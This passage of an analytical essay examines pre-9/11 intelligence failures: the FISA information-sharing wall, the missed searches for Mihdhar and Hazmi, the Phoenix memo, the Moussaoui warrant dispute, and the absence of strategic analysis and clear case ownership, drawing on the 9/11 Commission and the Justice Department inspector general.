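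The NSA's reports combined the two kinds of restriction. After the FISA court's order, the NSA had to mark any intelligence it sent to the FBI that was derived from FISA surveillance. Checking every report would have delayed them all, so it put a caveat on all its counterterrorism reports. Nobody could share their contents with criminal investigators or prosecutors without the NSA's approval, unless there was a direct threat to life. Any document that drew on a report had to carry the same caveat. The blanket caveat probably got intelligence to the FBI's intelligence staff faster, as the NSA intended, but it also made criminal agents wait for permission to see material that had no connection with FISA.

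The CIA sent finished reports to other agencies but kept its more detailed operational cables to itself. FBI agents who read only the reports could not know what the cables added.

These rules restricted even warnings that officials wanted to spread. On July 5, 2001, the CIA briefed officials from the INS, the FAA and several other domestic agencies at a meeting with Richard Clarke. Those present understood that they could tell their superiors but could not send advisories to the field. A White House official remembered the instruction as "do what you can" within the limits of classification. The INS representative asked for a summary to send to her field offices but never received one.

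### January and May 2001: no law in the way

*The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on the summer of 2001, describes four occasions that year when officials could have resumed the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi. The Commission lists them as the fourth to seventh of ten missed opportunities.

In January the FBI and the CIA were working together on the Cole bombing and shared a source who knew Khallad, the al Qaeda man who had helped to direct it. A CIA officer showed the source two of the surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The source did not recognize Mihdhar, but he said he was 90 percent certain that the man in the other picture was Khallad. Investigators later established that the man was Hazmi, though Khallad had also been in Kuala Lumpur. The identification meant that Mihdhar had met an organizer of an attack that had killed American sailors, yet nobody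 at the CIA resumed the search for him or told the FBI.

The FBI agent working with the source did not understand his languages. Meetings had to be short, so the CIA officer, who was a friend, usually did not translate for him. The agent relied on the reports the CIA sent out afterward, but the identification appeared only in an internal CIA cable. When two agents from New York flew out on February 1 to question the source about Khallad, the same CIA officer sat in on the interview. Both agents later said that nobody told them the Kuala Lumpur photographs existed.

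Tenet and the CTC's chief, Cofer Black, testified that the FBI had known of the identification from the beginning. The Commission, which had documents that the CIA staff who drafted this testimony had not seen, concluded that the testimony was mistaken. The wall did not cause the failure to tell the FBI. It kept intelligence from criminal investigators and prosecutors, but no law barred a CIA officer from telling his FBI partner what their joint source had just said. The CIA officer doesn't remember the episode, and the Commission suggests that he may not have understood its significance. The CIA also habitually kept its operational cables to itself, so the FBI did not learn of the identification from them either.

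In May a CIA official on loan to the FBI's international terrorism section, whom the Commission calls "John", began to wonder where the next attack might come. He remembered Kuala Lumpur and searched the CIA's databases. On May 15 he and a colleague at the CIA reread the old cables, including those about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. John knew how dangerous Khallad was and concluded that "something bad was definitely up". But he was thinking about Malaysia, and he did not try to find out whether any of the men were in the United States or raise the possibility with his FBI counterpart.

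Nothing prevented him from sharing the intelligence. The CIA had lent him to the FBI so that the two agencies could work together, and he already had access to every relevant cable. Better rules on sharing would not have helped, because he never got as far as wanting to share.

### June 11: three photographs

John's interest did lead to a meeting. "Jane", an analyst at FBI headquarters, was helping with the Cole case and had been exchanging information with "Dave", an analyst at the CIA. Dave suggested showing photographs to the FBI agents in New York who had interviewed one of the Cole plotters, Fahd al Quso. John gave Jane three surveillance pictures from Kuala Lumpur and told her that one of the men was Khalid al Mihdhar. He did not tell her why they had been taken or that a source had identified Khallad.

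On June 11, 2001, Jane and Dave went to New York with an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit. Jane showed the agents the photographs and asked whether they recognized Quso. The agents wanted to know why these people were under surveillance and where the rest of the pictures were.

Jane did not mention the NSA's original reports on the planning of the Kuala Lumpur meeting, which she had found in a database of intelligence reports. They linked Mihdhar to the suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The New York agents would have recognized the link at once, because the facility had come up in their investigation of the 1998 embassy bombings. Jane concluded that the NSA's caveat on the reports meant she could not discuss them with criminal investigators.

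She was right that the caveat forbade her to pass on the reports without permission, which she did not have. She could have asked for it, but neither inquiry mentions a request before the meeting. It was also unclear whom to ask. The Commission describes the caveat as requiring OIPR's permission, while the text that the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General prints refers the reader to the NSA's lawyers.

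Dave knew far more. He knew that Mihdhar had a US visa and had given New York as his destination when he applied for it, that Hazmi had traveled to Los Angeles, and that a source had placed Mihdhar with Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he didn't volunteer it. He later told investigators that a CIA analyst was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers.

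Dave's explanation rested on originator control, not FISA, and he applied it while in a room with the people investigating Khallad's last attack. It is hard to say whether the CIA's rules really bound him that tightly. He had gone to New York with the others to help the Cole investigators, and he could have telephoned his superiors for permission that afternoon. The wall therefore explains Jane's silence fairly well but doesn't explain Dave's at all, and Dave had the facts that would have started a search.

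Two days later Mihdhar received a new US visa. He landed in New York on July 4.

### August: the search

That summer John asked "Mary", the FBI analyst at the bin Laden unit, to go through the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. She started on July 24 and found the cable about Mihdhar's visa the same day. On August 21 she found the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and understood immediately what it meant. The next day an INS representative told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country on July 4 and that there was no record of his leaving. There was no record of Hazmi leaving either, but they assumed he had left with Mihdhar in June 2000.

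Mary asked the bin Laden unit to request that both men be put on the State Department's watchlist, and their names were added on August 24. This might have stopped them twenty months earlier, but it could do little now because they were already in the country and the airlines did not check passengers against the list.

Jane took on the search inside the United States. She called an agent in New York to warn him and began drafting the formal request, which FBI staff call a lead. She did not send it until August 28. She wrote that she wanted work to begin as soon as possible, but she labeled the lead "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

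A supervisor in New York passed the lead to an intelligence agent and also sent it to the agents on the Cole case. One of the Cole agents contacted Jane and asked to take part. She told him he could not, because he was a criminal agent, and that he had to destroy his copy because it contained NSA information. At his request, she consulted the FBI's national security lawyers. She then told him that the Bureau could treat the matter only as an intelligence case, and that if anyone found Mihdhar, criminal agents could not even be present at the interview. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand. Jane answered that she had not made up the rules.

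In this case she was wrong about the rules. According to the 9/11 Commission, Mihdhar was wanted for a possible connection with the Cole bombing, so the agent could have looked for him under the criminal case that was already open. The NSA had also approved giving the agent its information. The Commission wrote that Jane "appears to have misunderstood the complex rules", and that everyone else involved had too. The Justice Department's inspector general put slightly more weight on the wall itself, finding that it and people's beliefs about it had kept criminal investigators out of the search. The two accounts are compatible. After five years of warnings about careers and contempt, a headquarters analyst who was unsure of the rule had good reason to choose the strict reading, which carried no risk for her.

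The search went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He began a few days later, checked criminal and driver's license records in New York, and tried the hotel that Mihdhar had listed on his entry form. On September 11 he sent a lead to Los Angeles.

The wall explains why this agent got the job instead of the experienced Cole investigators, but not why the lead was labeled "Routine" or why Jane took days to send it. The wall may have contributed to those problems too, because when Jane discussed the lead with John and with the acting head of the FBI's bin Laden unit, they seem to have talked only about whether to classify the search as intelligence or criminal. The Commission thought a larger effort might have found the two men, who were using their real names, but only with luck as well as skill. It rejected the claim of many FBI witnesses that agents could only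 have followed the men onto the planes, since the government could have held both for immigration violations or as material witnesses in the Cole case.

### The 2002 ruling

In October 2001 Congress passed the Patriot Act, which changed the certification in FISA from "the purpose" to "a significant purpose". The Justice Department had asked for "a purpose", which would have been looser. In March 2002 the department replaced the 1995 procedures with new ones that allowed intelligence agents and prosecutors to exchange any information and advice. The FISA court accepted the sharing but still refused to let prosecutors guide the surveillance itself, and the government made the first appeal in FISA's history.

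The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *In re Sealed Case* (2002) overturned the restrictions, relying only partly on the Patriot Act. The judges held that even the 1978 act had never prevented the government from using foreign intelligence to prosecute terrorists and spies. The act defines foreign intelligence to include information that helps to protect the country against terrorism, sabotage and espionage. The judges reasoned that imprisoning a terrorist is one way to protect the country against him, so evidence for his trial is foreign intelligence, and the courts had been wrong to treat prosecution and intelligence gathering as competing purposes. The reports of both houses of Congress in 1978 had said much the same, and the judges found it "quite puzzling" that the Justice Department had ever thought otherwise. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's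 summary of the case, they also held that the Patriot Act's new wording did not violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches.

It would be unfair to judge officials in 2001 by this ruling. Several appeals courts had endorsed the primary purpose test by then. The Court of Review remarked that, as far as it could tell, the government had never before argued to any court or to Congress that the 1978 act contained no such limit. A careful lawyer in August 2001 would have told the FBI that the test was the law. But the danger OIPR had feared since the Ames case was smaller than it seemed. In the appeals that had adopted the test for FISA, the judges had allowed prosecutors to use the FISA evidence.

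The wall's defenders still have a serious case. The Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* traces the barriers to a determination to stop the government from spying on people in the United States, and the abuses of the Hoover years were recent when Congress passed FISA. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Court of Review that it had long been concerned about a court that decides in secret after hearing only the government. The target of a FISA warrant cannot object to it beforehand, so limits on who may direct the surveillance provide some of the protection that a defense lawyer would provide in open court. The FISA court's judges unanimously wanted to keep those limits, and after about 100 inaccurate applications they had grounds for suspicion. Even agents on intelligence cases sometimes welcomed the separation, because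 a trial can expose the sources their work depends on.

These arguments support a much narrower wall than agents believed existed. James Baker, who later headed OIPR, told the Justice Department's inspector general that the FISA court worried mainly about prosecutors controlling intelligence investigations, and much less about agents receiving information. The court had approved applications in cases where agents and prosecutors talked extensively, as long as OIPR was present and the court knew what the FBI meant to do with the results. The Cole agent wanted to help look for a man whose name he had already read in the lead, not to control anyone's surveillance.

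## Recognition: warnings nobody was looking for

A misreading of the rules had kept the Cole investigators out of the search for Mihdhar. That same summer, other information reached officials who were free to act on it, but most of them did not see why it mattered. The last three of the 9/11 Commission's ten missed opportunities are failures of this kind. The earliest case, which is not on the list, began with a memorandum that an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote in July 2001.

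### The Phoenix memo

The agent, Kenneth Williams, had noticed that an unusual number of the people his office was investigating as Islamic extremists had studied at civil aviation colleges in Arizona, and he suspected that bin Laden was sending them. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General summarizes his evidence. An aeronautical engineering student had pictures on his walls of bin Laden and of Ibn Khattab, an Islamist commander in Chechnya, and told Williams that he considered American forces legitimate targets. Three of the student's associates were training as pilots. Another man, who had studied aircraft maintenance in Arizona in the late 1990s, had been in contact with Abu Zubaydah, an al Qaeda lieutenant.

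Williams proposed that headquarters compile a list of civil aviation schools, have the FBI build contacts with them, ask the other intelligence agencies for anything that bore on his theory, and seek authority to obtain visa information on people applying to study at the schools. He thought people with aviation degrees could get jobs in the industry and learn where to hide a bomb on an airplane or how to alter the plane so that it crashed, but he did not predict suicide pilots. He knew of no specific plot, so he marked the memo "routine" and expected headquarters to take at least a couple of months to deal with it.

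Three of the eight people he named as recipients read the memo before September 11. The FBI's computer system did not alert recipients. A clerk assigned each request to one person, and anyone else named on a message had to search the system for their own name. The Phoenix office did not enter the memo until July 27. A clerk then gave it to an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit, which handled extremists not covered by other units. She thought it belonged to the FBI's bin Laden unit, where another analyst agreed to take it. The first analyst closed the request on August 7, because her chief wanted requests closed promptly, and noted "no action at this time, will reconvene on this issue". None of the supervisors on the list saw the memo, although the acting head of the bin Laden unit heard a short description and agreed that it needed research first.

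The second analyst intended to do that research. She wrote a list of things to check on a yellow sticky note, including one about a former personal pilot of bin Laden's who had testified in the embassy bombings trial. She wanted to see whether al Qaeda had tried anything similar before. Then she went back to matters that seemed more urgent, including a would-be al Qaeda bomber under arrest abroad, and did not look at the memo again until after the attacks.

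The people who read Williams's memo gave similar reasons for not being alarmed. His evidence tied the students more closely to Khattab, or to a group that admired bin Laden, than to bin Laden himself. Middle Eastern men had long come to the United States to learn to fly because the schools were cheap and good. An agent on New York's bin Laden squad thought the theory was faulty because the Arizona terrorist cell he knew of dated from the 1980s. He was right that Williams had little evidence of a newer network, though two of the hijackers, Hazmi and Hanjour, had moved to Arizona the previous December.

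These were fair objections to the evidence. But Williams had asked headquarters to find out whether his theory was true, and his readers treated the weak evidence as a reason to wait. The 9/11 Commission thought the memo might have led the FBI to take its next case more seriously, but did not believe that prompt action on it would have uncovered the plot.

### A student in Minnesota

On August 15 a manager at the Pan Am International Flight Academy near Minneapolis, which trained airline pilots on simulators, called the FBI about a student named Zacarias Moussaoui. He was a French citizen with no pilot's license and about 50 hours in light aircraft. He had paid $8,000 to $9,000 in cash and said he wanted only to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747, as "an ego boosting thing".

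The case went to an agent whom the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General calls "Henry", a former naval intelligence officer who flew airplanes himself. Moussaoui's instructor told Henry that Moussaoui already knew how to use the controls for computerized flying, would "love" to simulate a flight from London to New York, and had seemed surprised to learn that the cabin doors could not open in flight. Henry found the interest in computerized flying ominous because Moussaoui had called the course a joy ride, and someone who wanted a joy ride would want to do the flying himself.

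Moussaoui had overstayed the 90 days his entry allowed, so the INS could arrest him immediately. A supervisor at FBI headquarters suggested following him first to identify his contacts, but Henry did not want him to have another lesson. INS agents arrested him on August 16. He had a knife in his pocket, $32,000 in the bank that he could not convincingly explain, and a passport showing that he had spent two months in Pakistan shortly before coming to the United States. Henry then sent headquarters a 26-page report concluding that Moussaoui was conspiring to commit a terrorist act, probably with a 747, and that the plan involved violence against people on board.

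Henry had therefore recognized the warning in Minneapolis within five days of the telephone call. He knew about airplanes and had met Moussaoui, but his report then went to people without that knowledge or contact.

### The warrant

Moussaoui refused to let anyone search his laptop and papers, so the agents needed a warrant. They needed it soon because they understood that the INS would deport him within seven to ten days.

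A prosecutor on duty the night of the arrest thought, from a brief description, that the evidence would support an ordinary criminal warrant. But the chief of the Radical Fundamentalist Unit warned that if the FBI tried for one and failed, it could not get a FISA warrant, because the FISA court would suspect it of trying to get around the refusal. This fear had the same origins as the wall. Coleen Rowley, the Minneapolis office's lawyer, also advised trying FISA first. In her letter to Mueller the following May she accused headquarters of preventing Minneapolis from seeking a criminal warrant, but she told the inspector general's staff that the choice had been "kind of a joint thing".

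To get a FISA warrant, the FBI had to show probable cause that Moussaoui was acting for a foreign power, which can be a terrorist group. On August 22 the FBI's Paris office passed on a French report that he had recruited a man to fight in Chechnya, where the man had worked for Khattab and died. "Martin", the headquarters supervisor on the case, told Minneapolis that this was not enough, because the evidence had to link Moussaoui to a "recognized" foreign power. By this he meant one the government had already named in an application to the FISA court, and he believed it had never named the Chechen rebels.

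FISA contains no such condition. It counts any group that engages in or prepares for international terrorism as a foreign power, whether or not the court has heard of the group before. Martin had treated the FBI's usual practice as law. In a 2003 report on its oversight of the FBI, the Senate Judiciary Committee attributed the Bureau's handling of the application to a misunderstanding of the legal standards, including the one for an "agent of a foreign power".

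It is less certain that the FBI would have obtained the warrant without the misunderstanding. One FBI lawyer pointed out that even if the rebels counted as a foreign power, the Bureau would still have had to show that Moussaoui was their agent. Another thought the link to Khattab was weak, because the French witness had no direct knowledge of it. But these lawyers were not well placed to judge, because headquarters staff consulted four FBI lawyers and briefed at least three of them only in conversation, without giving them Henry's report.

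A CIA employee told Henry that Khattab was an old comrade of bin Laden's. The FBI's Minneapolis office kept pressing headquarters, writing that it was "imperative" to search Moussaoui's belongings. That message became a defense exhibit at his trial in 2006. Martin replied that the case was not an emergency and that an ordinary application could take a few months. On August 27 he complained to Henry's supervisor that Minneapolis had worded its request to get people "spun up". According to his notes, the supervisor answered that he wanted to make sure Moussaoui did not crash an airplane into the World Trade Center. Martin does not remember hearing this. The notes also record Martin as saying of the evidence, "You have a guy interested in this type of aircraft. That is it."

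The FBI obtained a criminal warrant in the Moussaoui case within hours of the September 11 attacks. Its agents had learned almost nothing new about him, but they now knew what kind of attack the facts about him fitted.

### One analyst with both documents

The Phoenix memo came up once in the Moussaoui investigation before September 11. On August 22, "Robin", the analyst who worked with Martin, searched the FBI's files for Khattab's name, looking for a tie between him and a group the FISA court already knew. The search returned the memo because Williams had mentioned the picture of Khattab on the student's wall. Computer records show that she printed it.

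She told nobody about the memo and does not remember reading it at the time. When she read it after the attacks, she concluded, probably correctly, that it would not have strengthened the link between Moussaoui and a foreign power. But the memo mattered because in it an FBI agent had warned that extremists were studying aviation, and six weeks later the Bureau was holding an extremist who had been learning to fly a 747. Robin was trying to establish whose agent Moussaoui was, because the warrant depended on it, and hardly anyone at headquarters was trying to work out what he had been planning to do.

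Two FBI lawyers later said that if they had seen the memo, they would have taken the case to the Justice Department attorneys who dealt with the FISA court. One of the lawyers remembers asking Martin and Robin whether the FBI knew of anyone sending people to the United States for flight training, and being told no. Neither Martin nor Robin remembers the question. Their unit chief was first on Williams's list of recipients, but he did not see the memo either.

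The FBI's system was poor, but it still put the right document in front of the right analyst twenty days before the attacks. This case suggests that better search tools would not have solved the problem.

### The CIA, the FAA and the British

On August 23, CIA director George Tenet received a briefing on Zacarias Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". It reported that Moussaoui wanted to learn to fly a 747, had paid for his training in cash, was interested to learn that the plane's doors don't open in flight, and wanted to simulate a flight from London to New York. Tenet told the 9/11 Commission that he had seen no connection to al Qaeda. Because it looked like an FBI case, he did not raise it with the White House or the FBI, and nobody connected it to the summer's warnings of an imminent al Qaeda attack. Tenet knew about Moussaoui before the FBI's head of counterterrorism did,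 and the FBI's acting director first heard of the arrest on September 11.

Some of Tenet's staff had understood it better. A CIA cable to London and Paris on August 24 described Moussaoui as a possible "suicide hijacker". So at least one person at the CIA and one in Minneapolis had guessed the right kind of attack.

On September 4 FBI headquarters sent a summary of the case to the CIA, the FAA and four other agencies, but left out Henry's opinion that Moussaoui planned to hijack an airplane. The summary did include the FAA's comment that Middle Easterners often trained at American flight schools. Headquarters had told Minneapolis not to give the FAA its fuller report, so Henry went to the local FAA office to provide the missing information himself. The Commission found no sign that the FAA did anything in response.

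Proof of Moussaoui's connection to al Qaeda existed, and British officials were the most likely to find it because he had lived in London. The FBI's representative there delivered a written request on August 21. The CIA asked a second British service on August 28, and the FBI raised the case again on September 3, as an aside after a meeting on a more urgent matter. The British had many terrorism inquiries under way and did not treat this one as a priority. After the attacks they ordered new collection on Moussaoui, and on September 13 they received intelligence that he had been at an al Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan, which they passed on the same day.

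The FBI might have been able to link Moussaoui to the Afghan camps without British help. Ahmed Ressam, whom customs officers had caught in December 1999 bringing explosives from Canada to attack Los Angeles airport, was already cooperating with investigators, and after September 11 he recognized Moussaoui as someone he had seen in the camps. The Commission believed that either Ressam's identification or the British information would have settled the argument over the warrant. Ramzi Binalshibh, one of Atta's associates from Hamburg, had sent Moussaoui money, but to find the hijackers through him, investigators would have needed fast and substantial help from Germany. The Commission thought publicity about Moussaoui's arrest might also have disrupted the plot.

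### Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and "Mukhtar"

The CIA also had facts that made sense only together. Prosecutors had indicted Khalid Sheikh Mohammed in 1996 for the plot against airliners over the Pacific, and CIA officers thought of him as a freelance terrorist. A small branch of the CTC was responsible for him until 1997, when a new branch for finding fugitives took over. The new branch was well suited to catching him, but it did no analysis and was separate from the bin Laden unit.

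In September 2000 a source reported that Khalid al-Shaykh al-Ballushi was a key al Qaeda lieutenant. The last name means "from Baluchistan", Mohammed's home region. The bin Laden unit asked for more information, received none and dropped the matter. In April 2001 CIA analysts began studying reports about "Mukhtar", an associate of Abu Zubaydah's who seemed to be planning attacks. On June 12 the CIA reported that a "Khaled" was recruiting people to join colleagues already in the United States and carry out attacks for bin Laden. In July the source of that report identified Khaled as Mohammed from a photograph.

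On August 28 the bin Laden unit received a cable saying that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar, but nobody connected it with the spring reports. Together, the reports would have shown the CIA that a man who had already plotted against airliners now worked with al Qaeda's leaders, was planning something and was sending people to the United States. Analysts learned only after the attacks that Mohammed had been in contact with a telephone that Binalshibh had used to talk to Moussaoui.

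The last step in this case required only matching a nickname, not guessing how al Qaeda would attack. A clerk or a computer program could have done it if someone had already decided that "Mukhtar" was a name to watch for. Even after a match, someone would still have had to ask what Mohammed wanted with recruits in the United States, and the 9/11 Commission found that no unit was responsible for working out what new reports about him meant.

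### Deciding in advance what to look for

Intelligence analysts had spent decades working on this problem. After Pearl Harbor they developed methods for detecting a surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind, and the 9/11 Commission found four elements common to almost all of them:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. For the most dangerous possibilities, identify indicators, which are observable events that would show that such an attack was in preparation.
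3. Where feasible, collect intelligence on those indicators.
4. Adopt defenses that would stop the attack or at least give earlier warning of it.

It matters that analysts list indicators before the reports arrive. An analyst who feared a Soviet invasion might list the call-up of reservists, and a dull report about reservists would then go straight to someone who knew why the call-up was on the list. Without the list, the same report would look like routine news.

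The Commission applied the method to aircraft used as weapons. In the first step, CTC analysts would have put themselves in al Qaeda's place. They knew that suicide attacks had become a main tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists. The Commission believed they would soon have seen al Qaeda's chief difficulty, which was finding someone willing to die who could fly a large jet. No terrorist group had ever had such a pilot.

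The indicators follow from that difficulty. The Commission gives two examples: possible terrorists training to fly large jets and possible terrorists trying to buy advanced flight simulators. An analyst could easily have added others. The table compares four possible indicators with what the FBI knew.

| Possible indicator | Phoenix memo, July 2001 | Moussaoui, August 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected extremist is learning to fly | Yes: three associates of one suspect were training as pilots | Yes |
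| The training is for large jets | Nothing reported | Yes: a Boeing 747 simulator |
| The training makes no sense as a career | Nothing reported | Yes: no license, no plan to fly professionally, paid in cash |
| The student has ties to al Qaeda | One suspect's contact with Abu Zubaydah | Only through Khattab, until September 13 |

Williams's July memo from Phoenix would have been a weak match for the indicator, and Moussaoui a strong one. The memo would still have mattered, because the person watching for the indicator would have had it on file when Minneapolis called about Moussaoui in August. The list would also have covered Hazmi and Mihdhar, who had asked to start their flight training on jets.

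Nobody took the third step, which was to ask for this information. Williams's proposals covered much of what that step required. If the FBI had had contacts at the flight schools, the schools would have known whom to call. The Pan Am manager called without prompting, but the San Diego pilot who thought Hazmi and Mihdhar were joking had no reason to. For the fourth step, the Commission listed defenses that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested, including stronger cockpit doors and new training for crews.

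Indicators also answer the objection that so many Middle Eastern men attended American flight schools. Their number makes "a Middle Eastern man is learning to fly" useless as an indicator, but people whom the FBI already suspects of extremism and who are learning to fly airliners are much rarer. The choice of indicators depends on the attack the analyst has in mind, though. Williams was thinking of bombs and sabotage, so he counted engineers and mechanics along with pilots. An analyst thinking of suicide pilots would have focused mostly on the three trainees.

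The Commission wrote its list after September 11, when the right scenario was obvious, while analysts in 2000 would have had to choose among many. But the CTC did use these methods on al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It knew how to do the work and did it for the attacks it thought most dangerous.

### The last resort

Several officials did imagine a suicide hijacking. In 1995 Abdul Hakim Murad, an accomplice in the plot against airliners over the Pacific, told the Philippine police that he and a fellow plotter had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it toward Washington, and the officials present had no clear answer. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped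 the idea as too unrealistic and distracting.

The FAA's intelligence office came closest to taking the first step of the method. In August 1999 its analysts summarized what they knew about bin Laden and hijacking, and listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the main scenarios. They judged it unlikely and called it "an option of last resort", because they thought hijackers would want to negotiate the release of Omar Abdel Rahman and other prisoners, which a suicide attack would not allow.

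The FAA's conclusion that a suicide hijacking was unlikely follows if bin Laden's main aim was to free prisoners. Earlier reports had suggested this, but al Qaeda had sent suicide bombers in trucks against two embassies only a year before. It was up to analysts who studied al Qaeda to test the assumption, and the CIA wrote no assessments of possible hijacking scenarios. Once the FAA had judged the scenario unlikely, nobody drew up indicators for it. Later, in a presentation for airlines and airports, the FAA mentioned suicide hijackings and added that "fortunately, we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction", although nobody had been looking for such an indication.

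### Who did strategic analysis

Drawing up scenarios and indicators is strategic analysis, the study of what an enemy is likely to do and how. Operational analysts help officers find or arrest particular people. In 2001 the government had plenty of operational analysis and very little strategic analysis.

The intelligence agencies' last joint estimate of the terrorist threat was from 1997. It was six pages long, mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda. The CTC had 30 to 40 analysts, most of whom worked on collection questions. John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, told the 9/11 Commission that their combined output "dramatically eclipsed" anything a new estimate could have said. The Commission agreed that many of their papers were very good, but found no complete account of bin Laden's strategy or of the scale of the threat he posed. Some experts doubted that the threat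 was so large. A few months before the attacks, the CTC's former head of analysis wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" attacks, which did not represent most of the terrorism the country was likely to face.

Tenet saw the gap in late 2000 and appointed a senior manager to fill it. The CTC set up a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, with permission to add about ten analysts, and then had trouble finding them. The new branch's chief reported for work on September 10.

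The FBI was worse off. In 1996 it hired 36 research specialists for international terrorism, and about half left within a year. By mid-2000 it had ten research specialists for all of counterterrorism. The only one assigned to bin Laden moved to another unit in July 2001, the month the Phoenix memo reached headquarters, and the Bureau did not replace her. In 1999 the FBI had promised to write a comprehensive assessment of the terrorist threat to the United States, and three years later it had still not written it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Falls Short in Assessing Threats to U.S., Report Finds* (2002). The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Recommendations and Conclusions* lists the lack of an effective analytical program among the systemic problems that affected both the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui case.

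More analysts would have shortened the backlog in which the Phoenix memo sat. But they would not necessarily have changed what the FBI did with their conclusions, because agents who ran cases could block an analyst's report. The Bureau's research specialists told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that they once proposed a paper on signs that al Qaeda was planning an attack. A supervisor in the New York office stopped it because defense lawyers in a prosecution might have been able to obtain it.

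## Ownership: nobody ran the case

By late August 2001, a CIA cable had called Moussaoui a possible "suicide hijacker", and an FBI analyst had immediately understood why Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles mattered. But the officials who had worked these things out could not give orders outside their own offices, and nobody with that authority was following either case.

### The missing physician

The 9/11 Commission's central explanation was that nobody was firmly in charge of any of the cases it reviewed. The Commission described a person in charge as someone who could draw on intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign work to any agency, check on progress, and quickly take an obstacle to someone senior enough to remove it.

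The 9/11 Commission Report compared the missing manager to a hospital's attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for a patient's whole treatment. The attending physician may know less about hearts than the cardiologist, but reads the entire chart and can order a test that no specialist thought of. In 2001 the government had specialists but nobody in that role. At their hearings, the commissioners kept asking witnesses who the quarterback was, meaning the player who tells the rest of a football team what play to run.

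Agencies without such a manager still sometimes helped each other. The Commission distinguished this cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks others for help with it, from joint action, in which the agencies define the problem together from the start. The meeting of June 11, 2001, was cooperation. CIA and FBI analysts showed surveillance photographs to agents in New York to find out whether they recognized Fahd al Quso. Nobody had called the meeting to discuss Mihdhar, although he was in the photographs and the CIA knew that he had a US visa.

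The law made it hard for anyone to do the manager's job. The DCI commanded CIA staff overseas, the secretary of defense commanded the military, and the Justice Department decided whether to seek arrest warrants. None of them would give up that authority, and the Commission thought their reasons understandable. These lines of authority met only at the White House, where Richard Clarke occasionally tried to direct operations. This sometimes worked but often caused friction.

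### Three accounts of Kuala Lumpur

The 9/11 Commission asked three CIA officials to say who had been responsible for following the men from the January 2000 meeting in Kuala Lumpur. James Pavitt, who headed the CIA's clandestine operations, said everyone involved had been responsible. He stressed above all that officers in the field ran operations and that headquarters existed to get them whatever they asked for. The field office where the suspects were at the time had the lead, he said. Yet he also said the CTC was supposed to manage all the parts of the operation.

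Pavitt was describing the CIA's traditional way of working, which the Commission granted had served well. An officer in Kuala Lumpur knows the local police and can judge what they will agree to. But Mihdhar passed through Yemen, Dubai, Malaysia, Thailand and the United States within about two weeks. Under Pavitt's rule, responsibility for him passed to another field office at each border, and the CIA had no field office in the United States that could take over.

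Cofer Black, the CTC's chief, remembered the operation as one among many, "considered interesting, but not heavy water yet". He recalled that word had reached Bangkok too late, but not why the case then lapsed. The head of the al Qaeda unit, one level below him, said he had not thought it was his job to direct what others should do. He paid no attention when the men scattered, and the operation stopped without anyone deciding to end it.

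Other evidence supports these recollections, though they came from men who had reason to place the responsibility elsewhere. The 9/11 Commission found that desk officers in the bin Laden unit did not have cases to follow from beginning to end, as FBI agents did. The desk officer moved on to other work when the trail went cold in January, and was no longer responsible for following up when the cable about Hazmi's flight arrived in March. "John", the CIA official on loan to the FBI, compared the CIA's method to a zone defense, in which each player guards an area, and the FBI's to man-to-man defense, in which each player follows one opponent. Because the CIA was watching places, it lost sight of suspects who left the area.

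Several officials on that list of missed chances did take charge. "Jane", the FBI analyst, took responsibility for finding Mihdhar inside the United States, and the Minneapolis agents kept pursuing the Moussaoui case. But they lacked access to anyone more senior. The 9/11 Commission notes that Jane saw the search as just another lead, and there is no evidence that anyone at the FBI above a deputy section chief discussed it in substance. In the Moussaoui case, the acting head of the Minneapolis office telephoned supervisors in the FBI's international terrorism section on August 27, but declined to go over their heads to the section's chief, Michael Rolince. Rolince had heard of Moussaoui twice, in passing in a hallway, and only as something Minneapolis might call to complain about.

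The Commission's diagnosis that nobody was in charge fits the Malaysian operation well, but it needs some refining for August 2001. Two cases that month had owners, but the owners were too junior to get help from other agencies, and they either saw no reason to call on someone senior or did not dare to.

### "We are at war"

The same gap existed at the top of the intelligence agencies. The best evidence is Tenet's "We are at war" memorandum of December 4, 1998, which he addressed only to CIA officials and to Joan Dempsey, who helped him manage the wider intelligence community. The CIA officials thought it was meant for others. According to the 9/11 Commission, the NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, also thought it did not apply to him, because nobody had told him of any shortcomings at the NSA.

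According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, Tenet also ordered his deputy to chair a group from several agencies and write a single plan against bin Laden. The deputy chaired at least one meeting, but the group soon turned to day-to-day operations. The CIA's executive director took over as chair, and few if any officers from other agencies came. Senior officers told the inspector general that nobody ever wrote the plan.

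The inspector general found that after the memorandum the CIA moved no money from its other programs into counterterrorism, while managers took funds out of the CTC's basic budget for other needs. Senior officers also believed that only Tenet could have settled a long dispute between the CIA and the NSA over their respective powers, but he left it unresolved.

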